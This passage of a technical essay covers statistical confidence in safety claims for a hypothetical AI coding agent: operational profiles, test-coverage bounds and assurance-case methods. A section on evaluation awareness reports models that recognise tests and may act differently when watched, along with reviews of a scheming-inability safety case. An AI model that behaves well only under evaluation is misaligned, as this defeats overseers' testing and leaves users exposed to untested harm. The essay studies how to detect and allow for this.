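An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which designers intend a system to work. The term comes from automated driving, where a domain might include motorways in daylight and exclude snow. The agent's operational profile, which is the mix of tasks it is actually used for, now includes migrations, although they were never in its operational design domain.

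If the contexts don't overlap and together cover all the work, then

deployed failure rate = Σ fᵢ × λᵢ,

where fᵢ is the share of tasks in context i and λᵢ is the failure rate there. This has the same form as the partition rule for confidence. Testing the agent helps to estimate λᵢ, but to estimate fᵢ the company has to know what its staff will ask for.

### How much a change in the mix can matter

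*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) calculates how far a test result weakens when the mix of demands changes. In one example, a protection system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of demand, but only six of the tests cover the third kind. If real demands come in the same proportions as the tests, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,000. If the third kind grows from 0.2% to 10.2% of demands, the bound rises to 40 in 1,000. These are classical bounds, like RAND's for self-driving cars, rather than degrees of belief.

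Six clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 39% at this confidence level, so the bound is 0.102 × 0.39, or about 0.04. The other 2,994 clean tests can't lower it, because all the system's failures might be of the third kind. Adding 300 clean tests of the third kind would lower the bound to 2.2 in 1,000, and adding 300 of every kind would restore the original bound.

As long as the worst-covered kind has at least a few tests, the bound is at most

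ln(1/α) × the largest value of fᵢ/nᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of clean tests of kind i and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. Only the kind with the fewest tests relative to its use affects the result.

The coding agent's 1,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on its rate of harm for the original mix of work. Migrations are a tenth of the new mix, and none have been tested. The agent might do harm in every migration, so no bound below 10% is possible for the new mix. Passing 100 migration tests would restore the bound of 3 in 1,000, but only because migrations are a tenth of the work. The agent could still do harm in up to 3% of them. If its true rate of harm on migrations is 5%, it has a 99.4% chance of failing at least one of the 100 tests.

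### Ban the work, test it or make a separate claim

The company could narrow the agent's scope by banning migrations. The 90.9% would then apply to everything the agent does, if the ban works. But staff might get around the ban by describing a migration as a bug fix, and if migrations still made up 2% of tasks, the overall rate would be 2 in 1,000. Removing the agent's permission to alter live databases would be more reliable than telling staff not to request migrations. Someone else would still have to do the migrations, and perhaps would do them no more safely.

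Testing the missing work assumes that the company knows what is missing and can imitate it, but test databases are often smaller and tidier than live ones. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, point out that the safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions, which they think excludes relevant evidence. The company can allow for differences between testing and real use by making the tests harder. If the tests contain a larger share of error-prone tasks than real use does, the agent should fail at least as often in testing as at work, so an upper bound on its failure rate in testing also applies at work.

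This needs two further assumptions. The mix of tasks within each type must be the same in testing as in use, and the assessor must be right about which types are harder for this agent. If the assessor knows only that these types tend to be harder for similar systems, then according to Salako and colleagues they can compare only the expected failure rates, because this agent might be an exception.

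The company could also make a less demanding claim about migrations, such as a harm rate below 1 in 20. With a uniform prior, 58 clean tests would give 95% confidence in that claim, while a claim of 1 in 1,000 would need 2,994. An assessor who is 90.9% sure of the original claim and 95% sure of the new one can be at least 85.9% sure that both are true. If both are true, the overall harm rate is below 5.9 in 1,000 as long as migrations make up no more than 10% of the work. Someone has to monitor that share, and anyone who quotes the original claim should also quote the new one.

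### Sharing data between contexts

A hierarchical model uses results from one context to improve estimates for another. It treats the failure rates in different contexts as draws from a common distribution and uses the results from all of them to estimate that distribution. If the agent does harm in kᵢ of nᵢ tasks in context i, a common version is

kᵢ ~ Binomial(nᵢ, λᵢ), with λᵢ ~ Beta(α, β),

plus a prior on α and β, which here are the parameters of the beta distribution. Suppose the results from other contexts suggest α = 1 and β = 99, an average failure rate of 1%. After 20 clean migration tests, the expected rate for migrations would be 1/120, or 0.8%. A uniform prior and the same 20 tests would give 1/22, or 4.5%. Evidence about other kinds of work accounts for the whole difference.

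*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) shows the benefit of hierarchical modelling with an example in which two models differ in accuracy across three tasks, one with few questions. Resampling the data gives a 95% interval for the difference that includes zero, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the models perform equally well. Hierarchical modelling reduces the noise from the small task.

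The model assumes the contexts are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results the assessor has no reason to expect one to be riskier than another. The coding agent's assessor does have a reason, since a mistake in a migration can destroy data. The assessor could add a term for riskier kinds of work, but three tested kinds provide very little data for estimating it. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) raise a similar concern about the nuclear industry's hierarchical models, which combine the records of supposedly similar systems. They say that similarity is often hard to demonstrate for software, and that assessors struggle to state beliefs about several systems at once.

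*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a joint model to nine benchmarks for AI agents. The model separates performance that should persist across benchmarks from performance specific to one benchmark, and doesn't assume the specific part will transfer to a new one. The paper warns that a prior can produce an estimate even where no data connect two parts of the comparison. With no migration tests, the beta distribution above would still give an expected rate of 1%, a fifth of the assumed 5%. The company could check how well sharing works by holding out one tested kind of task at a time, as in grouped cross-validation.

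### Dividing the input space into cells

For an image classifier, a context can be as small as a set of nearly identical pictures. The cell model described earlier applies the weighted sum at this scale. Zhao, Huang and colleagues introduced the model in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), and Dong and colleagues developed it further.

Dong and colleagues first measure the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. They make each cell slightly smaller than that, so all inputs in it should have the same correct label. They estimate how often real inputs fall in each cell with kernel density estimation, which smooths recorded inputs into a continuous distribution. They then draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. If a cell contains examples with different labels, they assume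 the classifier always fails there.

The method also gives an upper bound on the failure rate, but the bound doesn't allow for the model's assumptions being wrong. In the earlier two-dimensional test problem, the estimated failure rate was 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper bound was 0.4899%, although the classifier misclassified 1.8% of its test data. (The bound fits the paper's formula only if the figure printed as a variance is a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the bound should be 0.88%, still less than half of 1.8%.) The calculation also treats the estimates for different cells as independent, which Dong and colleagues admit is hard to justify.

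For images, Dong and colleagues compress each picture to 8 or 16 features, estimate the operational profile from those features, and test a random sample of cells. On a standard set of handwritten digits, weighting the cells by the operational profile gave a much lower failure rate than a plain average, so the profile must have put more weight on cells where the classifier did well.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and a docking cage. They traced how a wrong label could bring the vehicle too close to equipment it was inspecting. An engineer can use this analysis to derive a safety target for the classifier from one for the vehicle. The vehicle's target could be based on human divers' safety record, but they expect data on that record to be scarce. Training the classifier on deliberately altered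 images made it more reliable. On a physical wheeled robot that recognised traffic signs, the same kind of training cut average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and they warn that so large a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The underwater result applies only to the simulator's operational profile. The images came from simulated missions in a model of a wave tank. At sea, each kind of image would appear with a different frequency, and the failure rates would probably differ too. The method is also hard to transfer to a coding agent, because nobody has a measure of distance under which nearby maintenance tasks reliably have the same correct answer.

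### CUBICS: separate beliefs for each situation

Contexts are easier to check when people can name them. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides a system's design domain into situations such as "rain, high wind, night". It estimates how well a component performs in each situation and, separately, how often each situation occurs. Data can come from shadow mode, in which the component runs alongside the working system without controlling anything.

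The method records beliefs in subjective logic, which keeps uncertainty separate from belief and disbelief. After r successes and s failures, the uncertainty is 2/(r + s + 2). By default, half of this uncertainty counts towards success, so the expected success rate is (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), the same as with a uniform prior. If the component can't determine which situation it is in, the method splits each observation among the possible situations according to their probabilities. With an 80% probability of fog and a 20% probability of clear weather, for example, one failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for fog and 0.2 to the failure count for clear weather.

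Herd and colleagues first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and after 5,000 cycles the estimates were close to the true values. They then tested an object detector on a large set of driving images. The table shows its recall for people, the share of people in the images that it found.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.01% |
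| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.05% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.5% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 8.3% |

The pooled figure does not show the poor result in fog. When Herd and colleagues combined the results from each situation, they got the same overall recall but 21 times as much uncertainty, because some situations had little data and the frequencies of the situations were also estimates.

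The paper uses foggy dawn and dusk as an example where recall looks adequate but needs more testing. But the counts suggest that recall there is poor. With a uniform prior, the probability that it is 50% or better is only about 0.5%, assuming that the 22 results are independent. They may not be, since several people can appear in one picture.

The method depends heavily on correct labels for rare situations. Herd and colleagues' formulas suggest that wrongly recording 1% of the clear-day results as fog at dawn or dusk would raise expected recall there from 25% to about 51% and cut the uncertainty from 8.3% to 3.0%. When they moved clear-day results into other situations, they drew the milder conclusion that mislabelling mostly blurs the differences between situations, without creating false confidence.

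The number of situations also doubles with each yes-or-no condition, so ten conditions make 1,024 situations, most of which would have little or no data. The coding agent's company could avoid this by starting with a few kinds of task and splitting a kind only when its results vary.

### Contextual doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby classify the doubts that remain in a finished safety case as doubts about its logic, its evidence, or steps that are logically valid but unsound in the context of use. Barrett and colleagues tentatively add contextual doubt, which is about outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer can't control. They link it to the operational design domain. One example in their checklist is an attacker with undisclosed AI tools.

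This overlaps with doubt about whether a step is sound in its context of use, but a separate name is useful because the remedy is different. More tests of the coding agent can't show whether someone will plant a malicious software package next month, so the company has to keep watching for one.

Barrett and colleagues suggest monitoring the safety case while the system is in use, but they note that monitoring can fail too. When the danger is a new kind of attack, nobody can say exactly what to look for or how much harm a missed attack would do. They propose relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm that nobody predicted. The coding company could test its resilience by regularly restoring its systems from backup, which doesn't require knowing what will damage them.

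### What ends a claim

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey about robots, describes how changes in software, tools, human behaviour or tasks can make a supported claim lapse. Any update to the coding agent ends the claim about it by definition. Old results can still support a new claim, but Littlewood and colleagues show that using beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one can give results that are too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse.

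Suppose the assessor gave the old version a 90% chance of a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and a 10% chance of 1 in 10. If the assessor reuses this prior for the new version and it passes 100 tests, the results practically rule out the 1 in 10 rate, and the expected harm rate is about 1 in 10,000. But suppose the update would reduce a rate of 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, which is better but harder to detect. A version with a rate of 1 in 100 passes 100 tests 37% of the time, so passing doesn't rule it out, and the expected rate is about 4.9 in 10,000.

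New tools can undermine evidence even if the model stays the same. If the company gave the agent a web browser, the proof about its permissions would no longer apply, because the engineers checked only the old tools. New users may bring a different mix of tasks, even if the agent is unchanged.

Adversaries are a bigger problem than new users because they look for weak contexts, so a harm rate averaged over normal use doesn't limit the rate they can cause. If an outsider could make the agent attempt migrations, the relevant harm rate would be 5%, and 100 independent attempts would have a 99.4% chance of causing harm at least once. The rate could be even higher, because 5% is an average over ordinary migrations and an attacker would search for the ones most likely to go wrong.

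A claim about a frozen agent can also weaken over time, because the software and people around it change. Herd and colleagues warn that their method never reduces the weight of old data, so past successes could hide a recent decline. An assessor could instead reduce the weight of earlier results by, say, 20% a month. After three months, 1,000 clean tests would count as 512, and the confidence they give with a uniform prior would fall from 63% to 40%. The 20% is a guess about how fast the work is changing, and the assessor should justify it like any other prior.

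### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave differently in a test even if the test tasks are exact copies of real ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one real-use prompt, a simple classifier using each model's most informative layer would identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

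A model that can tell a test from deployment may not act on the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on this. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a model to act differently when it recognised a test, which showed that behaviour can depend on recognition. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that stating that they are being tested has little effect on how reasoning models behave. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Given this uncertainty, an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one model because it appeared to recognise the evaluation.

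In the weighted sum, "tasks the agent takes for a test" is a context that is common in testing and rare at work. Suppose an agent recognises 90% of the tests and never does harm in those. If the company has run 1,000 tests, only 100 of them provide evidence about real work. An agent that does harm in 1% of its real work would then have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests. If it couldn't recognise tests, the chance would be 0.004%.

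The assessor was 95% sure that the test tasks resemble the ones to come. That sideclaim must now also include the claim that the agent behaves the same way on both sets of tasks. If the assessor can justify only 80% confidence in the broader sideclaim, confidence in the company's claim falls from 90.9% to 76.6% (0.957 × 0.80). Checking samples of real work provides better evidence than running more of the same tests, although an agent might also behave differently when it expects someone to check.

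### Updating strength and scope after release

After release, the company needs one record of what the agent is asked to do and another of how well it does it. The first is easier to keep, because counting kinds of tasks doesn't require anyone to judge the results. Dong and colleagues suggest using this kind of data to re-estimate the operational profile while a system is running, with a method for detecting sudden changes. The second record takes more work. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that a deployed system has already produced the interactions, so the remaining work is to review and grade them. If the company can't grade everything, it should grade a random sample of each kind of task, because checking only visible failures or complaints would give a biased estimate of how well the agent performs.

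Suppose the company allows migrations after 58 clean tests and makes a separate claim that fewer than 1 in 20 migrations do harm. In the first month, the agent completes 600 tasks of the original kinds without harm. It also does 150 migrations, 20% of the month's tasks, and nine of them do harm.

The 600 clean tasks raise confidence in the original claim from 95.7% to 97.4% under the earlier conservative method, before the sideclaim is applied. The new figure should stay provisional for a while, since some damage takes months to appear. With a uniform prior, the month's migrations alone give only 22% confidence in the separate claim. The assessor shouldn't pool them with the 58 clean tests, which would raise that confidence to 60%. An agent that does harm in 6% of migrations would pass all 58 tests only about 3% of the time, so the test migrations were probably easier than the real ones,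 or the agent recognised them as tests.

The profile has changed too. With migrations at 20% of the work and a 6% harm rate, the overall rate is

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.06 = 0.0128,

or 12.8 in 1,000, if the agent's rate on the original tasks is exactly at the threshold. The risk from the agent has more than doubled in a month in which confidence in the original claim went up. The company could have acted before anyone graded a single migration, because the task count alone would have shown migrations passing the 10% limit on which the combined figure of 5.9 in 1,000 depended.

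## Judging whether the confidence figure can support a decision

Confidence rose during the coding agent's first month while the risk more than doubled, so a manager who saw only the confidence figure would have missed the increase in risk. Some safety engineers think confidence figures should not be used at all in deciding whether a system is safe to use, and two NASA researchers have argued in detail for caution.

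### NASA's review of 12 methods

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviewed 12 methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a worked example that gave a believable answer. Graydon and Holloway argue that one such example can't show that a method is reliable, although a single absurd answer is enough to show that it sometimes fails.

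Graydon and Holloway took the inventors' own examples, kept the rules and weights, and changed a few inputs, so that nobody could blame a strange result on misuse of the method. Nine of the 12 methods gave implausible results. The other three had no published example that they could reproduce and usefully alter.

| Change to the example | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| One of 21 hazards loses its supporting evidence | 0.80 out of 1 | 0.77 |
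| Operating records show that one of 21 hazards occurs far too often | 0.80 out of 1 | 0.78 |
| A critical airspeed sensor fails more often than the design allows | High confidence | Medium confidence |
| Confidence that the hazard list is complete falls from 99.9% to 0.1% | 89.996% | 86.404% |
| Nine hazards become one, with the same evidence | 1.85 out of 2 | 1.25 |

In the first three rows, the overall confidence figure stays high despite a serious problem in one part of the argument, because the evidence about the rest is good. Graydon and Holloway worry that a team would use the high figure as a reason not to investigate.

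The hazard-list example, mentioned earlier, is the most striking. (Bloomfield and Rushby print the lower input as 0.01%, but the original is 0.1%.) Working backwards from the results shows what went wrong. They are what the network would give if an incomplete list ruined the argument only 4% of the time:

0.90 × (1 − 0.999 × 0.04) = 0.864.

The inventors had called their own table of probabilities "very arbitrary". The example discredits that table, but a Bayesian network with a more sensible table would have reacted strongly to the same change.

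The result in the last row depends on how someone chose to group the hazards. Graydon and Holloway report a larger effect, in which merging 19 hazards into one cuts a score from 0.765 to 0.079 and makes an acceptable argument unacceptable. The 0.079 seems to be an arithmetic error. The method averages over the hazards, and three remain after the merger, so the score should be 0.555. Dividing by the original 21 instead of three gives 0.079. At 0.555, the argument would still pass the test they applied.

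Another of their examples may not be a fault. A method by Cyra and Górski gave "very low" confidence in the safety of a system with 20 hazards, although confidence in the control of each hazard was "high" or better. Confidence was "very high" for 13 of the hazards and "high" for three, which the method's scale puts at 0.8 and 0.6. If those were independent probabilities, the chance that all 20 hazards are under control would be 0.8^13 × 0.6^3, or about 1%. The result looks wrong mainly because 80% sounds like a lot of confidence, even when 13 separate hazards must all be under control.

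### Which replies succeed

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is that assessors using Assurance 2.0 check the logic and resolve all defeaters before they calculate anything. This deals with the faulty sensor and the bad operating records, since either would be a defeater and stop the assessment. It also deals with a hazard that has no evidence. It works less well for an only moderately doubtful subclaim, which can pass the logical check and then be masked by averaging.

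Their reply about hazard lists also succeeds. With completeness as a sideclaim, 0.1% confidence in the list would cut confidence in safety to 0.09%.

Their reply about splitting claims is weaker. They call it contrived to raise an average from 72.5% to 90.9% by splitting one subclaim into ten, but "the agent destroys data" could reasonably count as one hazard or ten. Weighting the subclaims by risk solves the problem only if someone can justify the weights.

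None of these replies answers the basic complaint that nobody has shown the figures are right. Bloomfield and Rushby show that their method avoids the known mistakes, but they report none of the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because they have different uses in mind. Graydon and Holloway object to releasing a critical system based on an unvalidated figure. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly want to compare arguments and decide where more work would help, and for that the figures only need to rank the branches of an argument roughly correctly.

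### What practitioners think

Diemert, Shortt and Weber studied the 19 practitioners mentioned earlier, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, participants doubted that a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number" or that the results would be trustworthy.

Such opinions help predict whether anyone will use the methods, but they are weak evidence about whether the methods work. Graydon and Holloway make this point about a survey that had the opposite result. After watching a presentation of one method, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate, and the other eight were neutral. Probably few people in either study had much chance to see whether a confidence figure turned out to be right.

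### Weighing evidence without numbers

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how two of the six reviewers applied part of the Bayesian approach. They asked whether each set of test results was more probable if the claim was true than if it was false, and sorted their answers into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They avoided numerical estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. More precise arithmetic also would not have settled the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to deployment.

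They found moderate confirmation that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two conclusions about its situational awareness.

Nine of the 11 awareness tests depended on the model realising that it had to change a configuration file, so the tests overlapped considerably. If each failed test doubled the odds that the model lacked awareness, 11 independent failures would multiply those odds by 2,048. If the 11 tests were equivalent to only three independent tests, the failures would multiply the odds by eight.

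The reviewers valued the process because it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but said the outputs were "not directly useful". That is unsurprising, since a manager can't decide whether to deploy a model based on "weak confirmation". The useful finding was that the evidence supported claims about the tests much better than claims about deployment, and the reviewers could have learned that from the questions alone.

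### Three alternatives to a single probability

Other researchers have tried to replace the single probability with something that shows how much the assessor knows. To compare the options, suppose a claim about the coding agent requires two things: that the agent performs well on the test tasks, and that those tasks resemble real work. The assessor is 90% confident about performance and 50% confident about resemblance, and treats the two as independent. Confidence in the claim is then 45%.

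The 50% could mean that nobody has compared the test tasks with real ones, or that people have compared them thoroughly and the evidence is evenly divided. The 45% is the same in both cases, but a day spent reading old bug reports might change the answer completely in the first case and probably wouldn't in the second.

Dempster-Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) illustrates this with an indicator light. An observer assigns 0.2 to "on", 0.5 to "off" and the remaining 0.3 to "on or off". The belief that the light is on is 0.2, and the plausibility that it is on is 0.5, which is 1 minus the belief that it is off.

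Subjective logic, which CUBICS uses, also keeps uncertainty separate from belief and disbelief. The base rate is the share of the uncertainty that counts towards the claim.

In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose that safety cases use three-valued logic, which classes each claim as true, false or uncertain. Most of them work at DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment.

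In the table below, performance has 80% belief, no disbelief and 20% uncommitted. With a base rate of 50%, this gives the same 90% as before.

| Method | Nobody has checked the resemblance | The evidence on resemblance is evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Single probability | 45% | 45% |
| Dempster-Shafer | Belief 0%, plausibility 100% | Belief 40%, plausibility 50% |
| Subjective logic | Belief 27%, disbelief 0%, uncertainty 73% | Belief 43%, disbelief 50%, uncertainty 7% |
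| Three-valued logic | Uncertain | Uncertain |

Dempster-Shafer theory separates the two situations most clearly, but a range from 0% to 100% doesn't help someone who has to decide today. Researchers also disagree about which of the many proposed rules to use for combining evidence from several sources. Bloomfield and Rushby think the theory is plausible for weighing evidence but a poor fit for the reasoning built on it. Guiochet and colleagues simplify the theory by ruling out disbelief, arguing that a finished safety case shouldn't contain anything false. Confidence and uncertainty then add up to 1, so a single number gives both, but the method can no longer distinguish ignorance from evidence against a claim.

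Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) apply subjective logic to a whole argument in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. For each link, the assessor gives one opinion on the conclusion if the premise is true and another if it is false. The assessor can keep an assumption as a condition on a claim, or discount the claim's confidence for it once and record this so that nobody discounts for it again higher up. In their example, every link has 95% belief and 5% uncertainty when its premise is true. Even with perfect evidence at the bottom, belief in the top claim is 86%, because doubt about the links accumulates. With more realistic evidence, the top claim has 74% belief, 5% disbelief and 21% uncertainty.

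This approach requires many judgements. That example has three pieces of evidence but seven links, each with its own pair of opinions. The rules Herd and colleagues use for combining evidence and subclaims also assume that the sources of information don't overlap. They say this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset. They cite a study in which practitioners' main concerns about quantitative methods were the extra effort and poor guidance.

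Subjective logic can also hide a conflict between pieces of evidence. Graydon and Holloway altered an example about an airport X-ray machine so that a proof supported the software with 95% belief and a failed test contradicted it with 95% disbelief. The combined opinion was 49% belief, 49% disbelief and only 3% uncertainty, although such evidence ought to leave engineers very puzzled. Adding a weak code inspection then raised belief to 51%. A reader who saw only these figures would not know that someone needs to find out why the test failed.

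Hafver and colleagues call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently one way, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy and the methods behind it are sound. A claim that falls short can serve as an assumption if someone can enforce it or detect when it stops being true; otherwise it is uncertain. If the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain. This rule is sensible because if the coding agent's tests turned out to be nothing like real work, the agent might still be safe, but the tests would not show whether it was.

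In an example from Hafver and colleagues, software that finds cracks in photographs matches human experts working from the same photographs. But the experts might find more cracks when they inspect the structure in person, so the claim that the software is as good as an inspection is uncertain. The method draws attention to the missing comparison, but it doesn't show whether the doubt is 2% or 50%, and Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested it on real cases. They warn against replacing "uncertain" with a probability of 0.5, because the result would look more precise than the knowledge behind it. Nobody understands well how language models work, so nearly every important claim about one might be rated uncertain, and a company would have no way to choose between two agents with that rating.

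For the coding agent, a range of probabilities with a reason for each end provides most of the benefit of these methods. An assessor who knows nothing about whether the tests resemble the agent's work can give that probability a wide range, while one with a lot of evidence on both sides can give it a narrow range around 50%. The DNV criteria are still a good checklist for deciding how wide a range should be.

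### Finding the input that matters most

Guiochet and colleagues suggest using a tornado graph to find out which ranges matter. The assessor moves one input at a time from its lowest reasonable value to its highest, holds the others fixed, and plots the change in the answer as a bar. The longest bars go at the top, which gives the graph its funnel shape.

The table does this for the 90.9% confidence in the coding agent's claim.

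| Input | Value used | Reasonable range | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the agent's behaviour in tests carries over to work | 95% | 80% to 99% | 77% to 95% |
| Likelihood ratio of the verification | 9 | 1.8 to 18 | 78% to 93% |
| Confidence in the 1 in 10,000 goal before verification | 50% | 30% to 70% | 86% to 93% |
| Chance of a blind spot shared by verification and tests | 0% | 0% to 5% | 86% to 91% |
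| Chance that test results are positively correlated | 0% | 0% to 5% | 88% to 91% |

The last two rows vary the dependence assumptions. These matter less here than the sideclaim about tests and work, though they would matter more after many thousands of tests. The agent did much worse on real database migrations than on test migrations, possibly because it recognised the tests, so the low end of the range for that sideclaim is realistic.

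The table can also guide spending. Another 1,000 clean tests would raise overall confidence from 91% to 93%. Evidence that raised confidence in the sideclaim from 95% to 99% would raise overall confidence to 95% and protect the company against the worst figure in the table.

Changing one input at a time understates the uncertainty, since several inputs could be wrong together. Confidence is 52% with the first three inputs at their low ends and 98% with all three at their high ends. The low combination is plausible if one overconfident engineer supplied all three numbers.

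### Comparing confidence with outcomes

These ranges are still judgements, so the company should check how accurate its assessors' past judgements have been. Barrett and colleagues compare an assessor to a weather forecaster. If it has been sunny on 19 out of 20 days for which the forecaster predicted sun, the forecaster can reasonably claim 95% confidence in the next such prediction.

Safety assessors seldom have a record like that. Graydon and Holloway point out that accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential. They would still like researchers to compile a historical record, because a figure that doesn't fall as accidents become more likely isn't measuring confidence in safety.

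The company can start with smaller claims that it can settle, such as "the sandbox has the settings in the specification". Suppose an assessor has given 95% confidence to each of 20 such claims. If the assessor is well calibrated and the claims are independent, about one should turn out false, and the chance of four or more is only 1.6%. Four false claims would therefore be good evidence of overconfidence. Testing a figure of 99.9% would take thousands of claims. A good record on sandbox settings is also weak evidence that an assessor can judge whether an agent recognises tests.

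Repeatability is easier to check. Graydon and Holloway describe an experiment in which Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge simple arguments. When the same student judged the same argument twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1 category on the rating scales. The results of Cyra and Górski's method differed from the students' answers by about as much. This agreement is encouraging, but they had used the students' answers to tune the method and don't mention testing it on held-out data. Repeatability alone isn't enough either, since an assessor who always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable.

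Graydon and Holloway also suggest having different people write separate arguments for the same system. If a second team's argument gave 60% confidence in the coding agent, the company should investigate the disagreement. Until it finds the cause, its range should include 60%.

### How much confidence a decision needs

Few of the 12 methods came with a rule for using the result. Graydon and Holloway give the example of a method that produces a confidence of 80%. Without a rule, nobody can tell whether that is far too little to use the system or more than enough.

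Barrett and colleagues say that the required confidence should rise with the harm a system could do. The reviewers of the DeepMind case considered severity, exposure and controllability, three factors that carmakers use. Severe harm was possible, exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and nobody had shown that people could control the outcome. The reviewers concluded that the case needed the most rigorous kind of evidence, which it didn't have.

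For losses that a company can afford, the required confidence follows from a short calculation. Let c be confidence in the claim, V the benefit of using the agent, and L the expected loss if the claim is true or false. Using the agent is worthwhile on average if

c × L(true) + (1 − c) × L(false) < V.

Suppose the agent would save the company $50,000 over 2,000 tasks. The company can expect at most two harmful actions if the claim is true, and 20 if it is false and the rate is, say, 1 in 100.

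| Average cost of a harmful action | Confidence required |
|---|---|
| $5,000 | 56% |
| $10,000 | 83% |
| $20,000 | 97% |
| More than $25,000 | No amount is enough |

The earlier range of 77% to 95% is precise enough for two of these decisions. At $5,000 the whole range is above the requirement, so the company can use the agent. At $20,000 the whole range is below it, so the company should not. At $10,000 the decision depends on where in the range the correct figure falls, and the company should look for better evidence about the sideclaim before deciding. Above $25,000, even certainty about the claim wouldn't justify using the agent, and the company would need a lower threshold.

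The loss if the claim is false also needs checking. If the agent's rate of harmful actions would then be 1 in 50, the required confidence at $5,000 rises from 56% to 79%, which is inside the range. The company can limit that loss by withdrawing the agent after its fifth harmful action. Under this rule, an agent with a rate of 1 in 100 would typically last about 500 tasks, which would lower the required confidence to about 24%. An agent exactly at the 1 in 1,000 threshold would have only a 5% chance of reaching five harmful actions. The rule works only if someone notices the harm promptly.

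An average cost can mislead when harms differ greatly. Graydon and Holloway constructed two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four levels of severity, paired differently. The worst failure had a frequency of 1 in a billion in one system and 1 in 1,000 in the other. A method that considered frequency and severity separately rated the two systems as equally safe. If the coding agent could destroy the company's only copy of its customer records, that harm would need its own claim and threshold. The calculation is also unsuitable for deaths or losses that would end the company, because most people would want a limit on the probability of such harms whatever the savings.

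### A model report for the coding agent

At the end of the first month, the assessor could give the company's managers the following report.

- Claim: the agent takes a harmful action in fewer than 1 in 1,000 maintenance tasks, on average over the mix of work below.
- Scope: one frozen version, with its current tools, permissions and sandbox settings, doing bug fixes (70%), package updates (20%) and new tests (10%) for the company's own maintenance staff. The claim covers three months, or about 2,000 tasks.
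- Outside the scope: database migrations. The agent did harm in nine of the 150 it carried out in the first month, and should lose permission to do them.
- Confidence: 91%, with a range of 77% to 95% if one input is wrong. If three inputs are all at their least favourable values, it is 52%.
- Evidence: 1,000 random test tasks without a harmful action, and a proof about the agent's permissions. The 600 harmless tasks of the listed kinds in the first month would raise the 91% to 93%, but the assessor has not counted them because some damage may not have come to light.
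- Main assumption: the agent behaves at work as it did in the tests. The assessor is 95% confident of this, but the migration results are a reason to doubt it, and 80% would also be defensible.
- Other assumptions: before the proof, there was a 50% chance that the agent's rate was at most 1 in 10,000. A worse agent had a 10% chance of passing the check. The test results are independent, and the proof and the tests have no blind spot in common.
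- Confidence required: 56%, if a harmful action costs $5,000 on average, the agent saves $50,000 and its rate would be 1 in 100 if the claim were false. At 1 in 50, the requirement would be 79%.
- Recommendation: continue with the listed tasks. Have someone who didn't write the tests grade a random sample of real work each week. Withdraw the agent after its fifth harmful action, and reassess it before any change to its version, tools or permissions.
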